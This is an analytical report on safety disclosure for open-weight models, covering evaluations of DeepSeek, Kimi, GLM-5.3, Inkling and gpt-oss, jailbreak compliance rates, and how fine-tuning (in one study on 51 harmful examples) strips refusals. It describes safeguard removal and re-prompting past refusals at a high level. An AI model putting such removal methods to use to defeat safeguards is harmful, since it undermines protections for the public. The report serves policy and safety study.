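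DeepSeek's supplementary material on R1 includes a safety evaluation. The company tested the model with public benchmarks, its own test questions, jailbreaks and prompts in dozens of languages, and compared it with named models from other companies. It rated the safety of the model alone as moderate, about the same as the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. The rating was much better when DeepSeek's external risk control system screened conversations. DeepSeek advised developers who run the open model in their own services to add comparable controls.

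With this information, a careful company could have seen that the good results depended partly on software outside the weights, and that it would need to build or buy a substitute. It could also have checked whether R1 was weaker in the languages its customers spoke.

| Element | January 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety test methods | None | Public and in-house benchmarks, jailbreaks |
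| Safety baseline | None | Named models from other companies |
| With and without external controls | Not covered | Both |
| Tester | Not applicable | DeepSeek |
| Hostile fine-tuning | Not mentioned | Named as a risk but not measured |

The September version still has weaknesses. DeepSeek tested its own model, and it warned about fine-tuning without reporting how much would undo the protections. The delay of almost eight months was a larger problem. By then, people had downloaded R1 millions of times, and DeepSeek had released an updated model in May. Nothing in the safety evaluation depended on peer review, so the company could have published most of it with the weights.

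### Government tests of open-weight models

CAISI, part of the US Department of Commerce, published its own evaluation of DeepSeek's models in the same month. The evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four US models on 19 benchmarks, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's models trailed the US models in performance, cost, security and adoption. With a common jailbreak, the May version of R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US reference models.

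This is more alarming than DeepSeek's own rating of "moderate", but the two evaluations used different versions of R1, different questions and different comparison models. Readers can see these differences only because both testers named what they used.

CAISI's next evaluation of an open-weight model, published on 12 December 2025, covered Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, which had been released five weeks earlier. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, K2 Thinking scored 40.0%, below both GPT-5 (73.5%) and gpt-oss, an older open-weight model (49.5%). On CVE-Bench, another cyber test, it scored 50.5%, compared with 42.2% for gpt-oss. Moonshot AI could have claimed that its model added nothing to existing open models, or that it added about 8 points, depending on which test it published. CAISI also measured political censorship, which was much higher in Chinese than in English, but published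 no results on how well the model's safeguards worked.

Estimates of how far V4 Pro trails the best closed models vary with the method. UK AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short cyber tasks and found V4 Pro comparable to a model released five months earlier. On the simulated company network, V4 Pro did worse than a weaker model from seven months earlier. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI put the lag at about eight months across several subjects. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, puts the average lag of the best open-weight models since January 2026 at four months. All of these estimates can be correct, but a developer could make its model look either harmless or nearly state of the art by quoting only one.

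Part of CAISI's figure comes from tests that developers could not have trained for. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 7 points on a popular public test of software engineering, but by 34 points on PortBench, which CAISI built and kept private. One possible reason is that public questions and answers end up in training data. PortBench may also be harder.

In the British tests, V4 Pro occasionally refused a cyber task, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times. A full run on the simulated network cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. Low prices make repeated attempts more practical, so cost is worth reporting next to a success rate.

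In the joint test of Kimi K3, the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop software exploits. K3 scored 32% on a benchmark for this task, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. However, it never gained full control of the target in 41 samples, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. The institutes tested the closed US models with their system-level safeguards switched off. This makes the capability comparison fair, but ordinary customers would get less help from those models than the scores suggest.

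### Whether testing after release is enough

Since outsiders can test any open-weight model, a developer might reasonably ask why it should publish its own tests. Outsiders have less reason to flatter the model and can test competing models the same way. They can also publish results quickly. Within two weeks of R1's release, Cisco reported that the model had failed to block any of 50 harmful prompts in Cisco's jailbreak tests, long before DeepSeek published comparable results. In EvalEval's collection, 92% of scores come from third parties, which suggests that outsiders already do most of the reporting.

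But tests after release come too late to affect the decision to publish, and NTIA wanted some models tested beforehand. The Kimi K3 test shows a possible middle course, which is to test a model after it is offered as a service but before its weights are published. Moonshot AI began offering the model as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The two institutes reported their results on 23 July, which left four days to respond. They also had to limit their tests because of how Moonshot AI hosted the model, and a full-access audit might have avoided those limits.

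Another problem is that government evaluations cover few models. UK AISI chose GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro because they were candidates for the most capable open-weight model in cyber tasks. That is a sensible use of a public budget, but it leaves out almost all of the millions of models on Hugging Face, including small image generators that already cause serious harm. Governments also choose which subjects to test, so a company that wants to know whether K2 Thinking gives safe medical advice will not find out from tests of hacking, mathematics and censorship.

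Outsiders can't learn from the weights which tests the developer abandoned or what it knew when it approved the release. Disclosure also makes outsiders' own testing more useful, because they can repeat a published test and see whether they get the same result. If DeepSeek had published R1's refusal rates in January 2025, Cisco could have checked them that month.

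## Disclosing how easily safeguards can be removed

A refusal rate describes an unmodified model. People deciding how to use or regulate an open-weight model also need to know its safeguard removability, meaning how easily someone could remove its refusals.

### Removal and jailbreaks

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways an attacker can get around a model's safeguards: using a jailbreak, changing the weights, or interfering with the model's internal activity while it runs. The last two generally require a copy of the model, although a fine-tuning API allows limited changes to the weights.

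A jailbreak doesn't change the model, so the user has to find wording that works and may have to do so again for the next request. Someone who removes the safeguards from the weights does it once, and the model then answers plainly worded requests. That person can also publish the modified model for others to download.

A model could do very well in jailbreak tests and still lose its refusals after a short period of fine-tuning. Disclosures often cover only resistance to jailbreaks. The US company Thinking Machines released the open-weight model Inkling in July 2026. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists as residual risks that the model sometimes complies with role-play and indirectly worded prompts on harmful topics. On safeguard removal, the card mentions only that the company tested "refusal-suppressed variants" to estimate what the model could do without safeguards. It gives no figures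 and does not indicate how hard it was to suppress the refusals.

Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can accidentally make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. Casper and colleagues list compression and merging with other models among the changes that can make a model less safe.

### The Partnership on AI clauses

Four clauses in the website version of the guidance bear on removability.

| Clause | Advanced open models | Specialised open models |
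|---|---|---|
| Test before release whether others could circumvent the safety features afterwards | Baseline | Recommended |
| Publish the methods, results, limitations and gaps of any evaluations conducted before release | Baseline | Baseline |
| Build in safety features that "cannot be easily removed or bypassed post-release" | Baseline | Baseline, if applicable to the model's domain and task |
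| "Provide appropriate transparency into safeguards while protecting integrity" | Recommended | Recommended |

None of them explicitly mentions publishing how easily safeguards can be removed. For advanced models, the first two together imply a duty to do so, because testing for circumvention is an evaluation and developers should publish the evaluations they conduct. Partnership on AI strengthens this link between testing and publication by telling developers to document their internal evaluations and use what they learn in their public reporting.

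The testing clause's example of circumvention is further training "designed to counteract the provider's safety interventions". Testing for that is clearly a tampering evaluation. But because further training is only an example, a developer that had tried nothing but jailbreaks could still argue that it had tested for circumvention.

The developer of a specialised model can meet the minimum without running the test, and would then have no result to publish. This fits poorly with the third clause, because the developer can't know whether its safety features are hard to remove unless somebody tries to remove them. The omission probably does little harm in practice, since the specialised category mainly covers models such as music generators.

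The fourth clause does not specify whose integrity is at stake. Presumably it means that developers should not publish details that would help people defeat the safeguards. A developer could stretch this to cover an embarrassing result, such as the model's refusals disappearing within minutes. But withholding the result would protect very little, because anyone with the weights can run the experiment. A developer can report what was needed to remove the safeguards, and what the model could then do, while keeping the training data, settings and modified weights private.

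Partnership on AI also uses looser wording for this test in its November 2024 checklist, where internal evaluations "can include" testing for circumvention after release. Its website still lists the test as a baseline practice.

Partnership on AI's checklist words the instruction to run the test more softly than the website does, but it is more helpful in other respects. It describes the test better, suggesting that developers fine-tune a model to make it as likely as possible to misbehave. It also passes on a suggestion that open models should face a higher bar than proprietary ones, because developers of open models can do less after release.

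### The evidence on durability

The demand for safety features that "cannot be easily removed" is the hardest of the four to meet. Apart from filtering the training data, the two main safeguards developers can build into the weights are refusal training and unlearning, which is further training intended to make a model forget a dangerous subject. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers have consistently undone leading versions of both within dozens of steps of hostile fine-tuning. Each step adjusts the weights once, usually based on a small batch of examples.

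Some methods are designed to resist tampering. Their inventors often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers attacked them, the best lasted several hundred training steps, a figure also given in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). These numbers are not directly comparable, since one step can use many examples, and the field has no agreed unit. Still, outside researchers have repeatedly broken defences that looked strong in the original papers. Tse and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated unlearning, apparently because the method had hidden the knowledge rather than erased it.

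Small differences in training settings can decide whether an attack on a safeguard succeeds, and a safeguard that resists one kind of modification may fail against another. A developer that calls a safeguard durable after one failed attack may only have picked the wrong settings. Safeguards that survive repeated fine-tuning tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency, which makes them unattractive to developers.

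Filtering the training data is a more durable safeguard, and some models trained on filtered data have resisted thousands of steps of further training. But Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack of that length might take minutes and cost tens of dollars. They are unsure whether the difficulty of finding suitable training data would slow attackers down. That difficulty would more plausibly hinder attackers trying to restore missing scientific knowledge than those trying to remove refusals, since Tse and colleagues report that attackers can remove refusals without collecting any examples themselves.

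Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at most make removing them laborious. Whether a developer can satisfy the Partnership on AI's guidance therefore depends on what "easily" means, which the guidance does not define. If it means that a competent programmer could remove the safeguards in a few days on a small budget, ordinary refusal training does not meet the standard. Thoroughly filtering the training data might meet it for a subject such as virology, as long as the user does not supply the missing information, but no known method meets it for every kind of harm.

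Partnership on AI lists the clause among its "suggested minimum practices", but a minimum that nobody can meet tempts developers either to ignore it or to claim more than they have shown. The clause would be easier to defend as a goal that encourages research. It would be more useful to ask developers to disclose how easily their safeguards can be removed.

A developer in this position should admit that it has not met the demand. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, an essay about the Inkling release, is admirably direct on the general point: "refusal behavior cannot be treated as a durable safeguard for an open-weight release". A statement about a particular model can go further. For the invented model M, whose refusals one engineer removed in two days, it might read:

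> M's refusals are not a lasting safeguard. One of our engineers removed nearly all of them in two days, for less than $500 and without specialist data. We also filtered virology out of M's training data, and this safeguard held through 2,000 steps of fine-tuning, the most we tested. We recommend that anyone who fine-tunes M, for any purpose, test its refusals again before releasing it.

### The safety gap

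Readers need to know how easily safeguards can be removed and also what the model can do without them. Removing refusals from a model with no dangerous knowledge gives an attacker very little. Dombrowski and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI therefore measure the "safety gap", the difference in "effective dangerous capabilities" between a model as released and the same model without its safeguards. By effective dangerous capabilities they mean the ability to give accurate, usable answers to harmful requests.

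A direct measurement would need realistic dangerous questions with answers from experts. Dombrowski and colleagues know of no such collection, and publishing one could itself be dangerous. They estimate two components separately and multiply them:

- Accuracy is the share of correct answers on nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are harmless but test knowledge related to weapons and attacks.
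- Compliance is the share of openly harmful requests that the model answers instead of refusing. The researchers wrote 1,111 such requests with the help of a language model, and another model judges the responses.

The figures in this illustration are invented.

| Version | Accuracy | Compliance | Accuracy × compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 |
| After removal | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.646 |
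| Safety gap | | | 0.611 |

Refusal training had suppressed the model's knowledge without reducing it. Removing the safeguards raised the share of harmful requests the model answers from 5% to 95%, which made its score about 18 times higher even though its knowledge declined slightly.

The gap can mislead if a developer publishes it alone. A model with no refusal training might score 0.646 both before and after, for a gap of zero, and be just as dangerous as the one in the table. Readers need both scores. They also need the components, because a model can score above zero by guessing. The questions have four possible answers, so a model that complied with 95% of requests and answered at random would get about a quarter of those right and score about 0.24.

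Dombrowski and colleagues applied the method to Meta's Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Accuracy on biology rose with model size from about 55% to 85%, and removing the safeguards barely changed it. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of harmful requests, whereas the modified ones complied with up to 95%. One removal method was fine-tuning on just 51 harmful examples.

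With safeguards on, most of the models scored below 0.05 whatever their size. Someone who tested only the released versions would have concluded that the largest was about as safe as the smallest. With safeguards removed, the larger models scored much higher, and the gap widened with size. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family showed the same pattern.

Removing safeguards by fine-tuning typically made a model's answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 points worse, though the drop was smaller for larger models. A second method, which needed no training, removed safeguards while leaving the quality of answers almost unchanged.

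These results cover two model families, neither of which had safeguards built to resist tampering. The multiplication also assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous questions as on harmless ones about related subjects. If it is less accurate on the dangerous questions, the score overstates the danger.

### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

The fullest disclosure of a tampering evaluation so far is the study by Wallace and colleagues, which OpenAI published with gpt-oss in August 2025. OpenAI examined whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger gpt-oss model to reach "High" capability, a threshold in its safety policy, in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. In biology, a model reaches this threshold by giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI also examined whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

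The policy also tracks AI self-improvement, but Wallace and colleagues left this out because the model was not close to the threshold and they doubted that fine-tuning would bring it much closer. They assumed a capable attacker who could gather specialist data and spend a million dollars or more on computing, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They then took the attacker's role and used OpenAI's own training tools to make one version of the model that no longer refused, and others with additional training in biology or hacking.

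The version without refusals turned down almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. The table shows how the versions with additional training performed.

| Domain | Compared with OpenAI's closed model o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | One point better on one of four internal tests and worse on the other three; about equal on outside tests | Best overall, often by a small margin |
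| Cybersecurity | Equal or worse on every test | No comparison |

The open-weight models were DeepSeek's R1, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, so a model that did no better than o3 was probably below it too.

A model that refuses to answer test questions can score far below its actual ability. The released gpt-oss scored zero on a set of long written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. After fine-tuning, it scored above 20%, the approximate level of human experts. It still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that skill.

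Hacking was different because the released model had never refused the hacking tests. Additional training produced gains too small to distinguish from chance, and no version completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. They thought that many attempts might be practical for someone searching source code in private, but would probably deter an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

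The study also explains why filtering appeared not to work for gpt-oss. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets roughly in half before training. The model then did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without that cut. A model trained on half of a large literature may have learned most of what the rest would have taught it, so the result is weak evidence against removing a subject thoroughly.

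Wallace and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their work. Their training datasets were fairly small, their tools were simple, and they did not try adding back the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Most of the tests used harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones. They did not fine-tune the competing open models, so they underestimated what those models could do. They also tested a near-final version of gpt-oss rather than the released one.

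The more important limit for removability is that the study was designed around a rich and expert attacker, so it shows the most that somebody could get out of the model, not the least effort that would remove the refusals. The main results establish that OpenAI's staff could remove them almost completely, but a reader can't tell whether a student could have done it for $100.

The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights, although Wallace and colleagues did not make the final risk judgement. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached High. Outsiders can examine the scores but cannot check that conclusion, because OpenAI has not published clear criteria for High. OpenAI told METR, which reviewed the method, that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but did not reveal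 them.

METR made 17 recommendations, which OpenAI's rules limited to changes OpenAI could make within 14 business days. OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR counted eight as implemented and one, on the criteria for High, as partly addressed. The review was under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had METR delete a reference to an earlier draft of the study, though METR says its conclusions did not change. The review still improved what the public learned. METR had asked for refusal rates before and after the fine-tuning and for a clearer description of the attacker's resources, and it judged that the published study provided both.

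### Minimum contents of a removability statement

Tse and colleagues consider testing under hostile fine-tuning necessary before an open-weight release, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes it in any worst-case risk assessment. Both call for testing, while the case for publishing the results comes mostly from Partnership on AI. No single text fully lists what to publish, but together they support publishing at least the following.

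| Content | Basis |
|---|---|
| Which safeguards are in the weights and which work only on a hosted service | Implied by Partnership on AI's clause on transparency into safeguards |
| Whether anyone tried to remove the safeguards before release, and from which version | Testing is explicit in Partnership on AI's baseline for advanced models; publication follows from the reporting clause |
| The kinds of modification tried, in general terms, including harmless fine-tuning | Partnership on AI asks for methods; Dombrowski and colleagues test both harmful and harmless fine-tuning |
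| The skill, data, time and money used | METR's recommendation to OpenAI on the assumed attacker |
| Compliance and dangerous capabilities before and after removal | METR's recommendation on refusal rates; Dombrowski and colleagues' two components |
| What remains untested or uncertain | Explicit in Partnership on AI's reporting clause; Tse and colleagues on uncertainty |

The fourth item measures how easily the safeguards can be removed, and it has the weakest basis. METR asked OpenAI to describe the resources available to the attacker it had in mind, but readers also need to know how few of those resources the testers needed to remove the safeguards. Until researchers agree on a unit, a developer could give several, such as the number of examples, the hours of work and the cost of computing.

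Results from tests of how easily safeguards can be removed need a date and a model version, like other test results. Tse and colleagues want developers to repeat the relevant tests after any material change to the training data, the training methods or the tools a model can use.

Trying to remove a small model's refusals costs far less than a study like OpenAI's. A developer that has not tried should tell users to assume the safeguards are easy to remove.

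## What open releases have disclosed in practice

Most developers of popular open-weight models have published little or nothing about how well their safeguards resist tampering. The main evidence comes from Casper and colleagues, who checked the documentation of sixteen model families in late 2025. Some later releases have included more information, and Meta has promised a risk report with every frontier release. Figures on how easily users can remove the safeguards are still hard to find.

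### The 2025 survey of model documentation

Casper and colleagues chose ten language models using Hugging Face download counts as of 15 October 2025. They took the ten organisations with the most all-time downloads among those that had released a foundation model that year, then picked each organisation's most downloaded model. When several sizes shared one report, as with Qwen3, they treated the family as one model. Because each organisation gets only one place, the list isn't strictly the ten most downloaded models. It includes no models from Meta or Mistral.

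They added image and video generators that other researchers had linked to deepfakes. They count five in the text but list six in the table, which also includes Stable Video Diffusion.

For each model, they looked for reporting on five kinds of safeguard:

- safe data curation, such as removing harmful material from the training data
- tamper-resistance training, which is meant to make safeguards harder to remove
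- tampering evaluations
- staged deployment
- model provenance, meaning ways to identify a copy of a model or trace what it derives from, such as a watermark in the weights

The grade depended on the amount of text: no mention, one to three sentences, a paragraph, or a dedicated section or paper. The table leaves out three of the five categories (tamper-resistance training, staged deployment and provenance) because all ten language models were graded "no mention" in them.

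| Model | Developer | Data curation | Tampering evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.3 | IBM | Dedicated section | No mention |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | Paragraph | Dedicated paper |
| Nemotron Nano | Nvidia | Paragraph | No mention |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | Paragraph | No mention |
| Gemma 3 | Google | 1–3 sentences | No mention |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 1–3 sentences | No mention |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | No mention | No mention |
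| EXAONE Deep | LG AI Research | No mention | No mention |
| GLM-4.5 | Z.AI | No mention | No mention |
| LLaDA-8B | GSAI-ML | No mention | No mention |

Of the 50 entries for ten models across five categories, 43 were "no mention". The image and video generators disclosed even less. Of their 30 entries, 28 were blank, and the other two, for FLUX and Wan 2.x, had one to three sentences each on data curation.

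The one tampering evaluation, OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, did not immediately set a norm. Within weeks, according to the Centre for Future Generations, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. Other people later published hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the safeguards removed, which readers of OpenAI's study could have expected.

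Casper and colleagues warn that "no mention" does not mean a developer did nothing. They also warn that they did not judge the substance of what they found, so one precise sentence about filtering would get a lower grade than a page of generalities. They say their table is not a scorecard; it records what developers wrote about.

Some of their choices make developers look better than they should. The data curation column includes paragraphs about safety fine-tuning late in training, but filtering the data before training is what makes a safeguard durable. "Six out of ten" therefore overstates how many developers reported such filtering. They also selected models released in 2025 but cite Granite documentation from 2024, so Granite's grade, the best in that column, may belong to an earlier version.

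Other choices in the survey count against developers. It leaves out companion filters, such as Nvidia's NemoGuard, because users can switch them off, so a company that put a lot of work into them could still have a nearly empty row. Casper and colleagues' chapter on staged deployment leaves out ordinary beta testing and focuses on technical methods, such as splitting a model between the user's device and the developer's server. A developer that only offered an API first might not have received credit.

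None of this changes the result on tampering evaluations much. If a large company had tried to strip its own model's safeguards and wanted people to know, it would have reported this in the technical report. The review of 37 model families by Paskov and colleagues used different criteria and found a similar shortage.

### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

The survey found no mention in any of the five categories for Z.AI's GLM-4.5. Ten months later, Z.AI made the most prominent staged release of an open-weight model so far.

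On 14 August 2026 Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the reason was the model's skill at hacking. Z.AI had trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, a test of developing working exploits, it came third among the models Z.AI tested, behind those two.

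Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.AI, write that vetted security partners evaluated the model first, that broader access and an API followed, and that the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The weights came with a permissive MIT licence. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, to the best of his knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly justified a delayed weight release on safety grounds before, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Concordia AI has its own connection to Z.AI, with which it published a joint framework three months later.

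Z.AI said its models had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel. The delay meant that maintainers of such software could start repairs before everyone had the tool, but two weeks is a short time to write a patch and get it installed around the world.

The delay is weaker evidence that the release was safe. Z.AI announced its length before the partners had finished their tests, and a fixed date does not show that a bad result would have stopped the release. The restrictions were also meant to be temporary. During the staged period, Z.AI limited the most sensitive exploit features to vetted partners, and it had added safeguards to reject malicious requests. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, still require organisations to register for their most capable hacking models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.AI acknowledged that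 it could not control how people modified or used GLM-5.3 once the weights were public.

The most useful disclosure would be what the partners found and whether the new refusals survived fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues' only cited source for the order of events is Z.AI's post on X from 14 August, two weeks before the weights came out. They worked with the people who ran the release and so were in a position to know what happened next, but readers cannot check it from that post.

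### Inkling and the case for adding no material risk

Thinking Machines published the weights of Inkling in mid-July 2026. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) notes that the company held back the weights of a smaller version, Inkling-Small, until it had finished testing. In *Inkling*, a post on his software blog, Willison (2026) described the model card as much shorter than he had come to expect from US labs and found almost nothing of interest in the separate document on training data.

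At the end of July, Thinking Machines explained its decision in the essay *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. The company had tested both models in three ways.

Its internal tests covered dangerous knowledge, such as weapons and hacking, and a broad range of ordinary misuse. They also included harmful prompts in text, images and audio, in 17 languages, each paired with a similar-looking harmless prompt. The pairing is sensible because a model can get a perfect safety score on harmful prompts by refusing everything.

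Four outside organisations had early access to the model. Scale AI looked for general violations of the company's rules, and Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, for example about self-harm. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous capabilities in weapons and hacking. Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage by the model.

In the third part, a tampering evaluation, the company fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and ran them through its tests on weapons and hacking. These versions gave no new help compared with existing open-weight models. Thinking Machines concluded from all three parts that publishing the weights would probably not materially increase the danger from open models.

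The essay has more information on removability than the documentation for nine of the ten language models in the 2025 survey. But Thinking Machines gives no scores, does not name the models it compared Inkling with, and does not say how much fine-tuning it took to remove the refusals. Readers learn the conclusion and the general method but cannot judge how close the result was.

The conclusion is also about marginal risk, so it shares a weakness with any comparison to the latest open models. Each release in a long series could pass by adding little risk over the one before. Thinking Machines partly anticipates this objection, calling such a finding "important but not sufficient". It says it also considered whether the model's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful capabilities easier to use. The company describes the essay as a high-level framework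 and has promised a fuller one with access criteria and conditions for stopping a release.

### Three releases compared

DeepSeek's V4 Pro is the best documented of the three recent releases in the table below, and an outside organisation, Concordia AI, produced the documentation.

| Release | Residual risk | Safety evaluations | Removability |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Weak resistance to attack could create risks, above all without external guardrails | Outside tests with and without guardrails, with scores | Not measured, because the testers had no access to the weights |
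| Thinking Machines' Inkling | The model sometimes complies with role-play and indirect requests; probably no material risk beyond existing open models | Internal tests and four outside testers | Refusals are not durable; versions without them gave no new help with weapons or hacking; no figure for the effort |
| Z.AI's GLM-5.3 | Z.AI cannot control how people use the model after release | Scores on two hacking tests; two weeks of evaluation with security partners | Z.AI cannot control how people modify the model |

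The entries in the table's first row become less specific from left to right, and the last column has no numbers in any row. V4 Pro and Inkling had serious safety testing, but someone deciding whether to host either model would still not know even roughly how long it takes to remove its refusals.

### Meta's promise to report on open releases

Meta's risk disclosure used to be poor. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues pointed out that Meta had released its most advanced open-weight models without publicly assessing them against its own safety framework, and that the framework did not commit the company to publishing anything. Later that year, Meta published a risk report with a smaller open release, the Code World Model. That report relied largely on a comparison with other open models.

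Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the second version of its policy, commits the company to publishing a preparedness report for each frontier release, whether closed or open. When it announced the framework, Meta said that the same standards apply to open models, API access and closed deployments.

Each report should include:

- the risk rating before safeguards, and the tests behind it
- the safeguards, and enough evidence to justify the rating of the risk that remains
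- how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's capabilities, including the time, resources and access they had
- results for comparable models
- the reasons for releasing the model

Meta can redact trade secrets and some other material but will explain why, as far as it can without creating undue risk. These promises are more specific about residual risk than anything in the Partnership on AI guidance. The list has no separate item for how easily others can remove the safeguards, though Meta will report on "adversarial robustness", which could include that. The framework covers only catastrophic risks from hacking, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control over AI, so it excludes risks such as wrong drug doses in a hospital.

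A difficult case for the framework soon arose. In August 2026, Meta announced that it would open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market (Fortune, 2026). It published them on 15 October under the name Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives the model's size as 816 billion parameters. The same day, the software project PyTorch announced ready-made support for fine-tuning the model in *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). Meta is keeping a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, proprietary, according to Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026).

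In its July report on the previous version, Muse Spark 1.1, a hosted model, Meta (2026) found that the model reached the "high risk" threshold before mitigation. Several layers of safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower", the level at which the framework allows deployment. If Muse Spark 1.2 is at least as capable, it probably reaches the same threshold before mitigation. But any safeguards that run on Meta's servers do not apply when users download the weights and run the model themselves.

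Meta's framework requires an updated report when a change materially alters the earlier risk assessment, and its example is a model that moves from closed deployment to open release. Readers of the report on the open version need to know which safeguards Meta counted towards the "moderate or lower" rating and whether it tested them against fine-tuning, because a rating carried over from the hosted version would be weak evidence of the open version's risk.

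Under the framework, a model with small modifications that increase its capabilities, including minor fine-tuning, keeps the original risk rating and needs at least equivalent safeguards. This rule is reasonable for Meta's own updates but fits open weights badly, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its refusals with a small amount of fine-tuning, and Meta cannot make them add equivalent safeguards.

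### Wider measures of transparency

Publishing weights does not make a developer transparent about other things. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores large developers on 100 indicators covering subjects such as training data, computing power, risks and use. Much of the score is unrelated to safety. In the December 2025 edition, the average fell to about 41, from 58 the year before. IBM, which releases open weights, came first with 95. Four other companies known for open weights scored below the average: DeepSeek (32), Meta (31), Alibaba (26) and Mistral (18). In the survey by Casper and colleagues, IBM was also the only developer with a dedicated section on data curation.

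Mistral, the leading European developer of open weights, scored low, which is consistent with an earlier criticism. Özcan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it had published only a framework for moderating inputs, without further testing of capabilities. They also noted reports that Mistral had committed to the EU's Code of Practice.

*Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a February 2025 progress report by Pratt and Tanjaya for Partnership on AI, examined what developers share about the effects of their models after release. This information matters because an estimate of residual risk made before release is a forecast, and someone has to compare it with what happened. The report covered four practices: sharing information on use, supporting research on social effects, reporting incidents and policy violations, and sharing user feedback. It found little evidence that anyone tracked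 and shared how people used open models. Across all four practices, developers collected some information but generally did not publish it, even in summary form.

An open developer has good reason to know less, but it can still do some of what Pratt and Tanjaya suggest, such as surveying users, placing identifiers in a model and tracking them, or publishing a summary of the complaints it receives. Meta already had a feedback form for its Llama models at the time. Most developers had a feedback channel, but few proactively published summaries of what they received.

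The 2026 edition covered 13 developers and divided the four practices into 19 activities. *Report on foundation model impacts released* (Smith, 2026) states that a few leading organisations were working out what to share and how, while the rest were slow to adopt the practices. The public now knows more about how people use models and how this may affect jobs, but still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. The 13 developers include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral but not Z.AI, Moonshot AI or Thinking Machines, so the edition doesn't cover some of the most important open releases of 2026.

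### Explanations for the gaps

Casper and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the blanks in their table. Developers may not be using the safeguards, they may be using them without writing about it, or effective methods may not exist yet. Cost, weak incentives and vague guidance are also plausible reasons, and which explanation fits varies by column.

The lack of reporting on tamper-resistance training and provenance is probably due to immature methods, since a developer without a working tool has little to report except that it lacks one. Outside researchers have repeatedly broken the training methods. Watermarks can become undetectable after common changes such as compression, merging or fine-tuning, and tracing the ancestry of the models on a site like Hugging Face with current methods would take millions of comparisons.

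This explanation is much weaker for tampering evaluations. Nobody knows how to measure every possible attack, but developers can already remove a model's refusals and see what happens, as Dombrowski and colleagues did with 51 harmful examples. It also doesn't explain why nobody wrote about releasing in stages, which requires no new science if an API counts as a stage.

Cost varies in the same way. A study like OpenAI's needs specialist staff and a lot of computing power, which is a real obstacle for a university group such as the one behind LLaDA-8B but not a convincing reason for Google, Microsoft or Alibaba to skip one. Casper and colleagues cite a data filtering method that used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, although it also removed many harmless documents. Once a developer has done the work, describing it in a paragraph takes very little effort.

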